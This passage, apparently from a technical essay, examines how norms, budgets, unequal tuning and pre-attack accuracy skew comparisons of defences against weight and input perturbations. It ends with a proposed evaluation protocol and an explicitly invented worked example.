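The two models perform almost equally well before the attack, but each defence beats the other by more than 12 points in the test that matches its training. A budget therefore needs to specify which weights the attacker can change as well as how much it can change them.

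### Robustness or higher accuracy

A defended network often scores better under attack partly because it was more accurate before the attack. Under the multi-step $L_2$ attack of 0.1, the defended CIFAR-10 classifier was 0.2 points more accurate than the undefended one, but it had been 1.8 points more accurate before the attack. The attack lowered the defended network's accuracy by 41.0 points and the undefended network's by 39.4.

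Ranking defences by how much their scores drop, instead of by their final scores, can also change their order. After 6-bit rounding, Zhang and colleagues' German–English model had the highest score of the three defended models, but it had lost 0.75 points, more than SAM (0.46) or AWP (0.56). These differences are small, but they show that a method can score highest on a robustness test only because it was more accurate to begin with.

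The drop in accuracy is not a sufficient measure either, because a network that does no better than guessing has almost no accuracy to lose. In *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier with plain adversarial weight training, using a radius of 0.01. Its accuracy under attack was 10% at a budget of 0.001 and 12% at 0.02. Accuracy hardly changed with the budget, but it was close to the 10% that guessing would score.

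Someone choosing a model to deploy can look only at the score after the attack, but supporting a claim about robustness also requires the score before it. It can help to measure the attack's effect only on examples that every compared network classifies correctly before the attack, although this leaves out the harder examples.

### How a comparison can favour one defence

An absolute budget favours networks with large weights. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by 10 changes no prediction, but the network then tolerates weight changes ten times as large. According to *Minimum sharpness* (2021), the parameter robustness that Sun and colleagues introduced is mathematically equivalent to a simple form of sharpness, so it also favours networks with large weights.

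This can happen unintentionally. Training against a fixed budget may favour larger weights, because they make the perturbation relatively smaller, though weight decay shrinks them. The effect can also put a defence at a disadvantage. Tsai and colleagues found that their defended network's weights were more tightly clustered near zero than an ordinary network's, so a fixed budget was relatively larger for the defended network.

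Scores based on loss instead of accuracy also depend on the scale of the last layer. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) confirms this for perturbed inputs.

If every defence is tested under the norm and radius that one of them used in training, that defence has an advantage. This doesn't guarantee that the defence will perform best, as the detector's poor gain under $L_2$ shows. The advantage is greatest when the test also uses the same attack as training, as the single-step test on CIFAR-10 did.

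Unequal tuning is harder to see. Zhang and colleagues trained SAM, AWP and their own method with the same radius only on CIFAR-10. For detection, they used an $L_2$ radius of 0.04 for SAM and AWP and 0.02 for their own method. For German–English translation, they used an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.0004 for SAM and AWP and 0.0006 for their own method. They tested with budgets of 0.0004 and 0.0005, so the larger budget exceeded the training radius of SAM and AWP but not that of their own method. Their method led SAM by about 0.9 at the smaller budget and 1.5 at the larger.

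Each method should be tuned over the same number of settings, with the same criterion for choosing among them. Using the same radius for every method would not necessarily make the comparison fairer, because the best radius can differ between methods. It also helps to compare each radius with the typical size of the weights. On a sentiment task with BERT, Zhang and colleagues report that SAM and AWP diverged at every setting they tried, while their own method worked with an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.5. BERT's weights start training with a typical size of 0.02, so the norm or the radius is probably a misprint, and nobody can properly repeat the comparison until someone establishes which.

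Testing at a single budget can make a defence look very effective or useless. When Zhang and colleagues attacked 100 weights of the detector, the defence improved its score by 1.1 points at a limit of 0.0007, 66.8 points at 0.0008 and nothing at 0.001. The undefended detector was almost unharmed at 0.0007 but scored zero at 0.0008, so the large gain comes almost entirely from raising the limit at which the detector abruptly fails. The defence raised that limit by at most 43%, and possibly by much less.

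Testing a defence under a second norm adds little if the budget for that norm is too small. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a defence against image changes of up to 8/255 per colour value under $L_\infty$, and then against changes of total length 64/255 under $L_2$. The defended system's scores stayed close to normal under $L_2$. The small $L_2$ budget is a simpler explanation for this than the paper's, which is that the $L_2$ attack spreads its changes across the pixels. On a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, the $L_\infty$ budget allows a change with an $L_2$ length of 12.2, 48 times the $L_2$ budget.

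### How far the evidence from inputs applies

Most of the evidence for ranking reversals comes from attacks on inputs. Croce and Hein tested traffic-sign classifiers with three kinds of image changes. The table gives the percentage of images on which the network was wrong or an attack succeeded, so lower is better. Certified training here means minimising a provable bound on the loss under attack.

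| Training | $L_1$, 3 | $L_2$, 0.2 | $L_\infty$, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.5 | 38.4 | 71.1 |
| Adversarial, $L_2$ | 44.0 | 27.2 | 58.9 |
| Adversarial, $L_\infty$ | 64.0 | 24.9 | 31.7 |
| Certified, $L_\infty$ | 87.8 | 41.1 | 36.1 |

Certified training halved the errors under $L_\infty$, but it made the network much worse than an ordinary one under $L_1$. The network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks did slightly better under $L_2$ than the one trained against $L_2$ attacks, so matching the training norm to the test norm doesn't always give the best result.

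One explanation is that attacks under different norms find different changes, as with Croce and Hein's non-overlapping $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ attacks. Every $L_2$ change fitted inside the $L_\infty$ ball on handwritten digits, but only 16% did on CIFAR-10. No $L_\infty$ change fitted inside the $L_2$ ball on any of the four datasets.

Harmful changes that fit inside both balls can be common even when the changes that attacks find do not overlap. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a limit on each colour value to three $L_1$ attacks. In 18 tests on ordinary classifiers, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success with limits of 32/255 or less. The attacks had made a few large changes because the $L_1$ budget allowed them, but usually did nearly as well without them. On two classifiers trained against $L_\infty$ changes,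 however, one of the attacks needed its large changes to keep 95% of its success. The shape of the ball may therefore matter more when comparing defended networks than when attacking ordinary ones.

The budget also affects comparisons between defences against input changes. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compares four defences on CIFAR-10 under $L_\infty$. Adversarial training had the lowest error of the four (38%) at a budget of 1/255 and the highest (92%) at 8/255. The paper also proves that for any two separate sets of budgets, one can construct a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. Of 22 robustness papers from major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget.

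Such reversals still occur among more recent defences. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied the budget around the standard one used by RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Under $L_2$, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. The paper proposes ranking each defence by how far its accuracy falls below the best achieved by any defence, measured across the whole range of budgets. This avoids choosing a single budget, but the ranking depends on which defences are included, and one number can hide where two defences' accuracy curves cross.

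The general warning applies to weights too, since it follows from the geometry of norms and the curvature of the loss. It is stronger for weights in one respect, because the $L_2$ length of a change can be a larger multiple of its largest entry. That multiple is at most 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, but can reach about 6,500 for ResNet-101's weights. The $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks that did almost equal damage to that network almost certainly lie outside each other's norm balls. Zhang and colleagues' results show that defences can still protect against both.

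Weight attacks differ from input attacks in other ways too. All CIFAR-10 classifiers take the same images with the same range of colour values, so a budget for input changes means the same thing for each classifier. A budget for weight changes may not, because two networks can have different numbers of weights, on different scales. Input attacks can also change each image differently, so a tester can combine several attacks by keeping the most effective one for each image. A weight attack changes the network for all images at once, so the tester should keep the attack that gives the lowest overall accuracy.

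### A protocol for comparing defences

1. State the threat before choosing a norm, including which weights can change and whether one change has to serve all inputs.
2. Test under the norm that fits the threat best and under at least two others with very different shapes, such as $L_2$ and a cap on the number of changed weights.
3. Match the budgets across norms and name the matching rule. A practical rule is to use the budgets that reduce a shared undefended network to the same accuracy.
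4. Tune every defence with the same effort and report the training norm, radius and number of attack steps for each. Train each one several times.
5. Attack each network separately, with single-step and multi-step attacks designed for each norm, and keep the most damaging result. Build the attack inside the intended ball. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished $L_1$ changes to meet a limit on each colour value, one attack succeeded on 4% of images. It succeeded on 92% when it respected the limit throughout.
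6. If a change found in one test also fits within the budget of another, count it in both. This check would have exposed the conflict between Zhang and colleagues' attacks on 100 weights and their $L_2$ attacks.
7. Plot the whole curve, from no change to the level of guessing, under both absolute and relative budgets. Include the accuracy before the attack and the size of the weights.

Here is a hypothetical example with invented numbers. A company wants to install an image classifier on devices that will round its weights to an unknown precision, and it also worries about memory faults that alter a few weights. It has two networks with the same architecture, one protected by defence A, which trains with $L_2$ perturbations, and the other by defence B, which trains with $L_\infty$ perturbations. The mild and severe budgets are those at which a multi-step attack reduces the undefended network's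 accuracy to 80% and 50%, respectively. The relative budget limits each weight change to a fraction of the typical weight size in its layer.

| Hypothetical test | Undefended | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| $L_2$, mild, multi-step | 80% | 91% | 87% |
| $L_2$, severe, single-step | 62% | 85% | 78% |
| $L_2$, severe, multi-step | 50% | 70% | 74% |
| $L_\infty$, severe, multi-step | 50% | 58% | 80% |
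| Relative $L_\infty$, severe, multi-step | 50% | 60% | 62% |
| 100 weights, severe, multi-step | 50% | 77% | 55% |

The developer of A could truthfully report a four-point lead under a strong $L_2$ attack, and the developer of B could truthfully report a 22-point lead under a strong $L_\infty$ attack. Under $L_2$ alone, the lead passes from A at the mild budget to B at the severe one. At the severe budget, A would still appear to lead if both defences were tested with only the single-step attack.

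B's large lead under $L_\infty$ shrinks to two points under the relative budget. The company finds that B's weights are about twice as large as those of the other two networks, which explains most of the lead. Rounding errors grow with the largest weight in each layer, so the relative test is closer to rounding than the absolute test is. The relative test shows almost no difference between the defences. For faults in a few weights, A is clearly better. To find out which defence handles rounding better, the company can round both networks to several precisions and measure their accuracy.
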